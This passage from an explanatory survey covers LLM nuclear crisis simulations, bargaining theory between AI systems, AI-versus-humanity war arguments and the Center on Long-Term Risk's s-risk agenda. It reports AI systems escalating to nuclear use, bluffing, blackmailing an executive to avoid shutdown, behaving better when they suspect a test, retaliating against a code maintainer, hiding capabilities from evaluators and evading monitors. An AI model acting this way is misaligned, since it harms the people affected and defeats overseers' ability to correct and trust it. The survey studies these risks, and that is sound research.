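GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. It reached the threshold for nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it behaved cautiously for most of 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would hold back. One turn before the end, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on the battlefield, which an accident turned into all-out war.

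If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a record as lopsided as GPT-5.2's only about 3% of the time. But the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes. In one, defeat would mean the destruction of the regime and "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story, though he thinks the deadline is the more likely cause.

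The theory of threats gives a reason to expect a model to escalate near a known end. As in the chain-store paradox, a player on the last turn no longer has a reason to protect its reputation, and in these games the opponent also has no chance to retaliate. But if GPT-5.2 had strictly followed the logic of that paradox, it would not have held back until near the end. Whichever explanation is right, Payne's advice to vary the time frame when testing a model holds, because a developer that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have concluded that it was safe.

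### Bluffs and threats

The models' signals often differed from their actions. Claude usually announced the low-level options it chose, but in 70% of the cases where it chose an option scored between 200 and 500, it went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had announced. This is closer to what Fearon means by bluffing, because the model overstated its willingness to fight. In open-ended games, its opponents came to expect restraint and pushed harder.

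Payne reads these gaps as deliberate deception, and some of the models' written reasoning supports him. Gemini, for example, described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. But by Payne's own account of the procedure, a player saw its opponent's signal only on the next turn, together with the action the opponent had actually taken. A false signal could therefore affect the opponent's later trust but could not mislead it about the move in question. (Another passage in the paper describes signals as communication within a turn, so the point is not entirely clear.)

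Payne also concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". On the next turn, the opponent chose a less escalatory option after 27% of them and stayed at the same level or escalated after the other 73%. Payne does not separate the opponents who stayed at the same level from those who escalated, or report how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened, so we cannot conclude from these figures that threats backfire. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to back them up, so the result mostly reflects one model whose threats had little credibility, and it fits the theory that such threats fail.

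Actual nuclear strikes and threats against cities did not work much better. Opponents de-escalated after 14% or 18% of them, depending on which of the paper's two counts one uses.

Another of Payne's claims is that high mutual credibility speeds up conflict. This would contradict the usual view that credible threats keep the peace. The evidence consists of the three games in which a model played itself:

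| Game | Did the players find each other credible? | First nuclear move | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | Yes | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | Yes | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | No | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

One of the two pairs with high credibility had the shortest game and the other had the longest. The two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The pair with low credibility made the earliest nuclear move. Each game also used a different scenario. At most, the Claude game is an example of two players who believed each other's threats and still escalated, which is consistent with the theory if both would rather fight than give way.

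### Accidents

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne had prompted the models to consider telling opponents when an escalation was unintended, but none ever did. The models on the receiving end treated accidents as deliberate and attributed them to the opponent's character. After one accident, for instance, GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude's signals had become unreliable and inferred that Claude was biased towards escalation.

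This is the study's best evidence for the theoretical claim that misperception can drive a conflict neither side planned. Kennedy, by contrast, held back after the U-2 shootdown in 1962. The models may not have been mistaken, though, in failing to tell their opponents that an escalation was accidental. A player that had escalated on purpose would also gain by calling it an accident, so an opponent had little reason to believe the claim. The players had no equivalent of an inspection or a hotline record to back it up.

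The accident rule also distorts the results. According to the forum post, accidents could only raise the level of a move, and they caused two of the three all-out wars. In those two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen options scored 725 and 950, which the accidents raised to all-out war. Both games ended immediately, so the players could not explain or make amends.

### The same model under other rules

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the AI company Scale AI wrote the scenarios. Half concerned escalation, and the rest concerned arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a real state and recommended one of five responses: no escalation, threatening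 conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Each model answered every version of every question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses in total.

Models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of escalation responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended threatening nuclear force far more often. Recommendations to use or threaten nuclear force together ranged from 8% of responses for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. GPT-5.2 was one of the eight models, so its behaviour can be compared with its play in Payne's tournament and in the experiment in Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

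| Setting | What GPT-5.2 faced | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns, with territory at stake | Reached the threshold in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | 12 to 20 turns, after which the side that was behind lost | Reached it in 100% of games |
| Touchent | One final move, with instructions to win and no possible retaliation | 100% of runs in English |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation to a real state, with no score | Under 2% of responses |

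The same model thus went from almost never using nuclear weapons to always using them, depending on the rules. In Touchent's game, launching always guaranteed victory, and the prompt mentioned neither civilians nor ethics. Some models still held back when they were already winning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of such runs in English and in none in Japanese. The language in which it reasoned seemed to matter most. Given the same English prompt, it launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% of the time when told to reason in Japanese. In Japanese it often wrote about moral consequences that the prompt had not mentioned. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch, but played once he presented the decision as a game.

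In the benchmark, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because some states do threaten nuclear use earlier than others. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by up to 8 percentage points, but the increase was clear for only three models.

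Researchers disagree about why models escalate in these games. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), published in the military affairs magazine *War on the Rocks*, attributes escalation to the training text. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to accept a defeat, and governments' public statements exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. A later article in the magazine, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggests that the cause is the objective the game sets. In its simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, the models avoided war even when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons, but that side used nuclear weapons when it was told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

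They ran each version only a few times. Their games also let players describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list, so they could not tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. Still, theirs is the nearest thing to a replication of Payne's study, and they found no escalation until the rules rewarded it. Touchent's results also suggest that the rules affect escalation, although the differences between models show that the rules are not the whole explanation. Payne's 21 games are too few to settle the matter. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and all three companies have since released newer models.

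Panda and Reddie add that games between models are evidence of how models behave, not of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Few studies so far compare models with people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gives models the same briefings and options as people in training exercises, a kind of comparison the nuclear studies lack.

### Bargaining and repeated games

Models seemed to behave differently in studies with milder settings. In the bargaining and surrogate-goal experiments described earlier, some models accepted most offers and some refused every threat, so a general label such as "stubborn" or "soft" is not much use for predicting conflict.

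Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in 2025 and recorded nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's kept cooperating even with hostile opponents and did badly as a result, while Anthropic's was flexible. Payne sees the same characters in his nuclear games, although the tournaments used an older generation of models. GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines suggests that a model's character may change when its incentives do.

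For a sample of questions, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the listed options and propose something else. On arms control, 14 of 24 responses did so, and all 14 proposed to cooperate on certain conditions. Models can evidently suggest deals of the form "we will if you will", which bears on the theory of conditional commitments. But none of these studies lets players bind themselves to such a deal or check each other's code, so they cannot test the theorems that rely on those abilities.

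### Blackmail

The experiments described so far told models to compete or asked them for advice. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether a model would make threats on its own. The model managed the email of a fictional company and had a goal to pursue. It learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and three models from other companies did so in about 80%. Anthropic had arranged the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to save itself. Instructing the model not to do such things reduced the rate of blackmail but did not eliminate it.

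This is extortion in the sense used earlier, and the threat is credible because a model about to be shut down has little to lose by carrying it out. But the tests only counted threats, so they do not show how often models would have carried them out if the executive had refused.

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 7% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was probably a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released later in 2025, almost never blackmailed anyone in such tests but often remarked that it seemed to be in one. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs of that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Its improvement is therefore probably real but smaller than the measured rates suggest.

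*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that being tested changes how models judge war. This could bias the results of crisis games in either direction. A model that treats the game as a test of its ethics may hold back, while one that treats it as a board game may launch missiles when it would never advise a government to do so.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it knew of no case of this kind of blackmail outside tests. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of a widely used programming library, described something close to it. After he rejected code that an AI agent had submitted, the agent published an article attacking his character, which he took as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent had not set terms in advance, so this was closer to retaliation than to a threat. But a maintainer who had read about the case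 might hesitate to reject another agent's code.

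## Whether capable AI systems would go to war with one another

The models in those simulations could not read each other's code, sign a binding treaty or build a joint successor. Future systems might be able to do all three, and some writers expect them to settle almost every dispute without fighting.

In a passage reproduced in *Value handshakes*, a page on the forum LessWrong, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that capable AI systems would have reasons to avoid war. He imagines that humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. A war between them could destroy either one, would divert resources into weapons, and might leave the winner vulnerable to a third party. The loser might do something desperate that ruins everything for both. And if both could predict who would win, fighting would be pointless.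 Alexander suggests that they could instead merge into one system that holds both sets of values, weighted by each side's strength.

Suppose the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war with the thumbtack AI, and the war would destroy a tenth of the universe's resources. Fighting would then give the paperclip AI an expected 54% of the original resources and the thumbtack AI 36%, while a merged system could give them 60% and 40%. The parties would have to write this division of resources into the merged system's goals. If paperclips and thumbtacks took the same resources to make, a system that maximised 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks would make only paperclips, and the thumbtack AI would do better to fight.

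If two AI systems merged into a single successor, the merger would address both of Fearon's main causes of war, which are private information and the inability to commit to a deal. If each system can prove its strength, neither can bluff about it, and after the merger neither original system remains to break the deal.

### Why capability might not be enough

Clifton accepts that AI systems may be much better than people at making promises and proving their intentions, but gives three reasons why they might still fight.

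Two AIs that cannot read each other might be able to design successors that can. But if that takes a long time, an AI that does the work could fall dangerously far behind a rival that spends the time gaining strength. Clifton considers this pressure to move fast most plausible early on, when several systems are improving quickly.

Another reason AI systems might go to war is that they may be able to do damage before they can make binding deals. An early system might be able to start a destructive conflict long before it could examine a rival's inner workings or foresee how its commitments might clash with those of others. Until then, it would handle secrets and promises little better than people do. Events so far fit this order. Autonomous agents have already broken into outside computer systems, but nobody has shown two rival AI systems binding themselves to a treaty that each could check.

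The last reason is computational and could apply even to very advanced systems. A complex civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on too many things to summarise. A rival could learn this only by running computationally demanding simulations of what that civilisation would do in many situations, and would still need proof that the simulations were accurate.

Even if every promise is credible, the problem of incompatible demands remains, and greater capability may create new ways for it to arise. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated bargaining policy but can't yet prove that she has done so. Meanwhile, Bob might commit to a high demand to try to influence her. To discourage him, she could stop receiving information about his commitments until hers is ready, but Bob could do the same. Each might then lock in a demand without knowing the other's.

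Some optimists reply that very capable agents will reason alike, so an agent that makes a fair demand can expect the other to do the same. DiGiovanni objects that two agents can share a decision theory and still reach different decisions, for instance because they model the dispute differently.

Clifton's earlier warning about more credible commitments concerns partial gains. Perfect credibility and disclosure might remove the problems of secrecy and broken promises, but partial progress towards them could make matters worse. Suppose a threatener can do 100 units of harm to each target, and the targets' losses from giving in are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A target gives in if that loss is smaller than the loss it expects from refusing.

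| Chance that the threatener carries out a refused threat | Targets that give in | Threats that end in harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 80% | 16% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

With the number of threats held fixed, as in the table, raising their credibility from 20% to 50% makes harm more common. Raising it from 50% to 100% would end the harm, but only because every target would give in.

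### States and factions that use AI

A war between governments or factions would not require any AI to have goals of its own. The dispute would be between people, and all the causes covered earlier could apply, particularly fear of a rival's growing power and automated systems that escalate too quickly. War would start only if leaders expected to lose more from an AI-driven shift in power than from fighting, or if they lost control of a smaller clash.

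AI advisers could help by making forecasts more accurate, but better forecasts can also prevent a deal. Suppose two states each have an even chance of dominating the world after a rapid advance in AI, and each would rather have half of the gains for certain than gamble on getting all of them. Both would sign an agreement to share. If they learn who will win before they sign, the future winner has no reason to do so. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some valuable deals depend on shared uncertainty, so waiting for more knowledge and reflection would rule them out. The agreement would still have to bind the winner afterwards, so the commitment problem remains.

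### Several misaligned systems

AI systems with goals that nobody intended might compete with one another for computing power, energy or control of institutions. All of Clifton's causes of conflict could apply, as could any spite the systems had picked up in training. A war would require at least two systems with comparable power, enough independence from their developers to fight, and conflicting goals. Copies of one model might not have conflicting goals, since they might bargain as a single party.

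One proposal for controlling such systems is to play them off against each other, for example by having one supervise another. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that the systems might ally against people instead. The abilities that help AI systems avoid fighting each other would also help them form such an alliance. Peace among them can therefore be bad for people, though a system might still betray its allies if people could credibly offer it more.

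Competition could also protect people. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, describes rival superintelligences that live off what humans produce. A system that takes too much drives people to its rivals and loses future income, so it limits what it takes. This works as long as people can move and the rivals compete by attracting them rather than fighting to control them.

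### AI systems against humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals. He limits the argument to systems that reason strategically and have roughly human-level power, because much weaker systems would pose little danger and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with us.

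The AI side would not need a government. Goldstein suggests that AI systems could pool money through cryptocurrencies, organise strikes and set up forces to protect one another. They could also fight a civil war inside a weak state, much as an oppressed ethnic group might.

Goldstein argues that humans and AI systems would probably disagree about who would win. The outcome would be hard to predict because test scores do not translate into odds of victory, AI systems behave unpredictably in new situations, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. He notes that this difficulty alone would not produce disagreement, because both sides might be equally unsure. But they may analyse the evidence differently, and people may assume that AI can never be more than a docile tool. Suppose each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting, and humans are certain of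 victory. They will refuse any deal that gives them less than 90%, so a deal is possible only if the AI side puts its own chances at 20% or lower.

Power is also likely to shift quickly. More data and computing power improve AI systems, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI may speed up its own development. Goldstein adds that the most important disputes would be about power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and one that wins the right to improve itself becomes stronger. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right shifts power somewhat. This seems too strong, because Fearon's result on small concessions, described earlier, suggests that the sides could trade limited improvements without war if each step changed the balance only slightly and both could check that neither had gone further.

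Goldstein's other argument is about how far a war would spread. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human armies often gain that confidence from shared boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. An AI side may have no civilians or cities of its own, and its data centres may be inside our cities.

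Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI abilities, limits on their growth, trade with AI systems and a role for them in democratic institutions. He also borrows the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of a published price list, which could match each human city to a cluster of AI computers. Some of his proposals are in tension. He suggests giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica so that a war would have borders, but also tying them to existing countries so that they don't form a state of their own.

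In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks whether a peaceful bargain would leave people better off than they were before AI, which is a harder test than avoiding war. In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people gives up resources only to keep what they supply or to avoid the damage they could do.

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a fifth of them to live as well as before. If the AI would lose 5% of its output without human help, and people could destroy another 30% in a conflict, the AI can gain from a deal that gives people their fifth. If its output then grew tenfold while the damage people could do stayed the same, that damage would fall to 3% of its output, and the AI would give up at most 8%. It might still offer people something,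 and they might accept because fighting would be worse, but they would be poorer than before.

Mohseni's results weaken two of Goldstein's remedies, measurement and trade, as well as the separate idea of having AI systems police one another:

- **Measurement.** If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such a system has reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it is aligned. In the model, all highly capable systems do so if such systems are not too common and concealment is cheap enough. If evaluators would catch it half the time and continuing is worth 10 to the AI, concealment pays at any cost below 5.
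- **Trade.** In Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the proposal is to let AI systems own property and make contracts. Mohseni replies that this keeps the peace only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the contract, and that the gains from trade vanish once it no longer needs people.
- **Policing by other AIs.** Suppose aligned systems leave people 10% of their resources, and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones and confiscate 80% of what those hold. The expected penalty is 40%, so misaligned systems die out. If they become good enough at hiding that monitors catch only a tenth, the penalty is 8%, and they spread.

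Goldstein's argument covers the period when people and the AI are roughly equal in power, and Mohseni's extends to when the AI is far ahead. Together they make the first period look more dangerous. People who expect a poor bargain later have reason to halt AI development while they can, even if a deal could leave both sides better off. An AI that foresees this has reason to hide its strength or strike first. An early promise from the AI would remove the reason to halt, but someone would have to enforce it after the AI became much stronger.

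Mohseni's conclusion depends on assumptions that the paper states but does not prove. AI would have to become independent of people, and its productive power would have to grow faster than the harm people could do to it. An AI with modest goals might leave people alone. Near-perfect alignment becomes necessary only if the AI's appetite for resources grows without limit compared with human needs.

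Thompson is more hopeful about the same situation. A superintelligence that plans to stay has reason to take only part of what people produce, as a ruler who wants taxes next year does not ruin the peasants this year. If it has no long-term stake, people can threaten to produce only enough to live on unless it pays in advance. Both arguments work only if the AI wants what people make. Mohseni is thinking of cases like that of American horses and mules, most of which disappeared when tractors and motor vehicles replaced them on farms and roads.

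Early deals may still be possible. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* identifies three types of barrier to such deals and concludes that none rules out every deal. It recommends working on all three, rather than concentrating on making human promises more credible, and choosing deals that avoid a barrier. For instance, paying an AI promptly for revealing a security flaw would require less trust than promising it a share of future wealth.

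### Civilisations that meet in space

Alexander's paperclip and thumbtack AIs belong to the most distant scenario, in which mature AI civilisations expand until they meet. War would require more than one such civilisation, either because another species built AI or because distant colonies from Earth had drifted apart. One side would also have to be able to attack the other across enormous distances.

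Such civilisations would probably no longer face the pressure of an early race, and they would have had ages to develop ways of making binding deals. The limits on disclosure would matter more, because there would be much more to inspect. Incompatible demands would also be a danger. Two civilisations a million light years apart would have to wait a million years for each other's first message, and by then either might have committed itself to terms the other would reject. They could not have agreed on anything beforehand, but each could have prepared a fallback in case its demands clashed with someone else's.

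### Whether there would be several powers

Most of these wars require a multipolar world, in which several AI systems or groups using AI have comparable power. A war between humanity and a single AI could happen without one, as long as people can still fight back.

Whether such a world arises depends partly on the size of the leader's advantage when progress speeds up. If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. Rivals can close the gap by stealing or copying a model, provided they have the chips to run it. A government could also stop its own companies from competing, or a developer with a clear lead could create several systems to check one another.

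Delaney and one of his readers disagreed widely, as described earlier, about how likely the first country to develop superintelligence is to gain a decisive advantage. Neither estimate is quite a forecast of the number of AI powers, because a country without a decisive advantage might still have the only superintelligent system, and one that defeated every foreign rival might still have several competing systems at home. Mohseni mostly treats AI as one party and sometimes as a population of competing variants, without estimating which is more likely. A world with several AI powers might also not last, since a war or a merger could reduce them to one.

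## Astronomical suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda

The conflicts described so far destroy things the parties could have shared. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies such conflicts mainly because it fears that one party could carry out a threat to make enormous numbers of beings suffer, an outcome it considers worse than destruction.

### What counts as a suffering risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" means large compared with the future suffering that people could expect to influence.

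An earlier definition required far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. When the Center on Long-Term Risk introduced its 2020 research agenda on LessWrong, a reader objected that this would include a future in which people settled many planets, each with about as much suffering as Earth has now, and wasn't sure that such a future would be unacceptable. The group was already reconsidering the wording and later changed it.

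An s-risk differs from an existential risk, which threatens to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The 2016 essay gives the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Humanity would have flourished, with ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, but the suffering would still be vast.

The group names three routes to such an outcome: accident, malevolence and conflict. Factory farming is the usual comparison for accident, because its suffering is a by-product of cheap meat. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* notes that the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from about 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. A future civilisation might similarly cause suffering by running detailed simulations of evolution or using digital minds as labour. Malevolence means that somebody with great power wants others to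 suffer. The Center for Reducing Suffering gives Hitler and Stalin as examples of how much harm one such person can do. In a conflict, a party might create suffering because it has threatened to, even though it doesn't want that suffering for its own sake.

DiGiovanni also lists natural s-risks, in which a civilisation fails to prevent suffering that nobody caused, such as that of wild animals on many planets. Many of the scenarios involve digital minds, and philosophers disagree about whether software could suffer.

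### The argument from conflict

The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in December 2019, in its introduction to the 2020 agenda, that threats against altruistic values "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". Expected suffering is the amount of suffering multiplied by its probability, so an unlikely event can account for most of the total. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a future civilisation accidentally devotes 0.01% of its resources to processes that involve suffering, and a 0.1% chance that someone carries out a threat using 10% of the resources. The threat would account for twenty times as much expected suffering as the accident. If it used only 0.1% of the resources, it would account for a fifth as much as the accident. The claim therefore depends on both how often threats would be carried out and how large they would be.

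The argument starts from powerful agents with opposed values that have to bargain. They might be AI systems, or states and factions using AI. This step fails if one power dominates or if rivals merge their goals. It also fails if none of the powerful agents cares about suffering, because then nobody would give anything up to prevent it.

Some of these agents must then threaten what others care about most. According to the theory of critical risk, a target should yield to a less credible threat if the threatened harm is greater, so an agent that has trouble being believed may threaten the worst harm it can. The Cold War is a precedent, since each side threatened the other's cities. The Center for Reducing Suffering considers it conceivable that a side in an escalating war would make such threats to force the other to yield. They would be less likely if targets had a known policy of refusing,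 or if threatening a rival's territory or computing power worked just as well.

Altruists are vulnerable to threats against sentient beings. A state can defend its own cities, but an agent that cares about suffering everywhere can't protect minds that a rival creates on the rival's computers. The more weight the agent gives to suffering, the less suffering a rival needs to threaten. If one altruist minds suffering a hundred times as much as another, a threat one hundredth the size should extract the same concession from it. A surrogate goal could redirect such threats, and they would have no force against an altruist who was sure that software can't suffer.

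For threats to cause astronomical suffering, some must also be carried out, which can happen for the same reasons as war. A threatener may misjudge how much its target will bear, or commit to carrying out its threat before it learns that the target has committed to refusing. Perfect disclosure and commitment could prevent this, as could fallbacks such as safe Pareto improvements.

Finally, the scale has to be vast. Software is easy to copy, and space contains far more resources than Earth. But a threatener only needs to make its threat just credible enough to work, and then the target's expected loss from refusing equals what it would lose by complying, however terrible the threatened harm. If the target would lose 10 by complying, a 10% chance of a harm of 100 is as persuasive as a 1% chance of a harm of 1,000, because the expected loss is 10 in both cases. Vast expected suffering therefore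 requires either vast demands or threateners that bind themselves more firmly than they need to. Both seem possible. An AI might demand a share of all the resources within reach, and a rival could verify a commitment to certain punishment more easily than a commitment to exactly a 1% chance of it.

If each of the five steps had a 50% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the whole argument would have about a 3% chance of holding. At 20% each, the chance would be about 0.03%. One reply, given in the 2016 essay, is that there are many routes to astronomical suffering and only one has to occur. Twenty independent scenarios of 1% each would give an 18% chance that at least one happens, but these scenarios are not independent, because most require powerful AI, expansion into space and digital minds that can suffer. The reply is also a better argument for concern about s-risks in general than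 for a focus on threats.

### Would anyone carry out such threats?

Critics of the argument say threats should rarely be carried out, since capable agents would see that both sides lose. A commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda for safe Pareto improvements argued that smart agents would solve the problem with a policy like the graded refusals described earlier, under which agents gain nothing by making threats. The group replied that such a policy deters only a threatener that expects it, and another agent may already have committed itself while expecting a different policy.

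Still, the group concedes a lot to this objection. It expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default unless an early mistake rules them out, and DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. A claim about expected suffering could still be true, but the rarer such threats are, the more suffering they would have to cause for it to hold.

The human record doesn't settle the matter. States often refuse compellent threats, and most ransomware victims in Coveware's recent figures refuse to pay, so threats do fail. But the closest human equivalent to a threat against everything the target values is a nuclear threat, and no state has carried one out against another nuclear power. That is reassuring, though the evidence covers only a few decades and a small number of states, and some nuclear crises ended peacefully partly through luck.

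Another objection is that harming a rival's values wastes resources. Rohin Shah, then the editor of the *Alignment Newsletter*, made a related point in a comment on the 2020 agenda. He argued that an AI with no moral concerns would have little reason to prefer that people suffer rather than cease to exist, and that there is little reason to expect an actively cruel one. He therefore considered conflict and carried-out threats the most plausible route to s-risks. After another commenter mentioned suffering in simulations, Shah clarified that he meant the largest s-risks, in which something deliberately maximises suffering.

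The more resources a threat takes to carry out, the more likely the target must be to give in for the threat to be worth making. Suppose a threatener demands a tenth of all resources and would use 1% of them to carry out the threat. The threat is worth making if the target is more than 9% likely to give in. If carrying it out would take a tenth of all resources, the target must be more than 50% likely to give in. After a refusal, the threatener would also rather use those resources for its own goals, and the longer the punishment lasts, the more it would save by stopping. An astronomical punishment therefore needs a threatener that can't undo its commitment or is spiteful enough to want the harm anyway. This is a serious problem for the idea that such a punishment would last very long, and it is one reason the group's work on spite matters to the argument.

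### Does it depend on giving suffering special weight?

Whether threats could cause vast suffering is an empirical question, but whether preventing it should come before other aims depends on one's moral views. The 2016 essay frames this second question as a comparison between the ratio of happiness to suffering one expects in the future and the amount of happiness one thinks would make up for a unit of suffering. Suppose the future will contain 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. Someone who thinks ten units of happiness make up for one of suffering will want humanity to survive, while someone who thinks it takes a thousand would rather improve the future than make it more likely to exist. The Center on Long-Term Risk thought the expected ratio was above one, and plausibly quite a bit above, but considered some effective altruists' estimates of a million to one far too high.

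DiGiovanni describes several moral views that favour the group's priorities. On some, intense suffering outweighs any amount of happiness. Others include the Asymmetry, the claim that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Classical utilitarians, however, may care more about securing a large and happy future if s-risks are unlikely enough.

Uncertainty about morality might strengthen the case for reducing s-risks, since nearly all moral views count severe suffering as bad but disagree about what is good. The philosopher William MacAskill instead concludes from this uncertainty that humanity should first make sure it survives, so that it has time to work out what matters. DiGiovanni replies that people tend to have already lost control in futures with s-risks, so preventing extinction would not preserve their chance to reflect. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical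 analysis of purported risks and disasters*, weighs astronomical suffering together with extinction and the loss of positive value, partly because measures against one may make another more likely.

All long-term aims face a further problem, known as cluelessness, which is that it may be impossible to tell whether an action today will help or harm in the distant future. DiGiovanni proposes looking for conditions that would last for a very long time once established, such as the goals of a dominant AI system, and influencing whether they arise. However, *Bracketing Cluelessness*, a 2025 paper by DiGiovanni, Clifton and two others that appears on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research list, argues that altruists may set aside effects about which they are clueless, which favours helping people in the near term.

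### The 2020 agenda

Volunteers founded the Center on Long-Term Risk in July 2013, and it spent $28,422 the following year, according to its *Transparency* page. It was called the Foundational Research Institute for some years, and it belonged to a Swiss charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation, until it moved to an independent British charity at the end of 2021. Its early essays covered all kinds of s-risks. The agenda that Clifton published in January 2020 concentrated on conflict, which the group considered one of the most important, solvable and neglected routes to s-risks. The group supported separate work on malevolence and concern for digital minds.

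The agenda is about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton expected such AI to change how agents make commitments, rewrite themselves or build successors, and predict one another. The losses from failed bargaining might also grow as the parties become more powerful. The agenda has six parts after its introduction.

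In the part on strategy and governance, Clifton asks which distributions of power are least likely to end in catastrophe, and warns that research on the balance of power between states suggests the answer is more complicated than having a single dominant actor with no equal to fight. Clifton also asks how policymakers could concentrate or spread AI capabilities without feeding an arms race, and whether developers must make certain engineering choices early for their systems to be able to read each other's code later.

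The part on credibility concerns commitments, including those to carry out threats. It builds on program equilibrium, Tennenholtz's 2004 theory about players who submit programs that can read one another. Clifton wanted to extend this theory to machines that can modify themselves and verify only some of each other's inner workings.

Peaceful bargaining mechanisms are strategies that avoid destructive conflict and that rational agents would prefer to strategies that lead to it. Clifton's examples include surrogate goals and settling a dispute according to the outcome of a random run of the trusted war simulator described earlier.

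The part on current AI architectures proposes experiments with systems researchers can already build. In 2020 Clifton and Maxime Riché developed learning tit-for-tat, a family of algorithms that pursue an agreed measure of total welfare and punish a partner that departs from the plan. In two simulated social dilemmas, agents using it cooperated with copies of themselves and avoided exploitation by selfish learners. Later experiments by Stastny and colleagues showed that this approach is weak when partners use different measures of welfare. Clifton also wanted to know how different kinds of multi-agent training affect behaviour, and what decision theory a trained agent in effect follows.

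The agenda's section on humans in the loop covers people who use AI as a tool, and AI systems that defer to human overseers. People don't bargain like the rational agents of game theory, so Clifton proposed using behavioural game theory, the study of how people actually play, to learn how people and AI systems would bargain with each other.

Under "foundations of rational agency," Clifton asks how agents with limited computing power should make decisions, and whether an agent should consider non-causal links between its choices and outcomes. For example, a program playing against an exact copy of itself can expect the copy to make the same choice. The dispute over whether to refuse a blackmailer who predicts her victim's choice also depends on whether agents should consider such links.

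### From a list of problems to two research programmes

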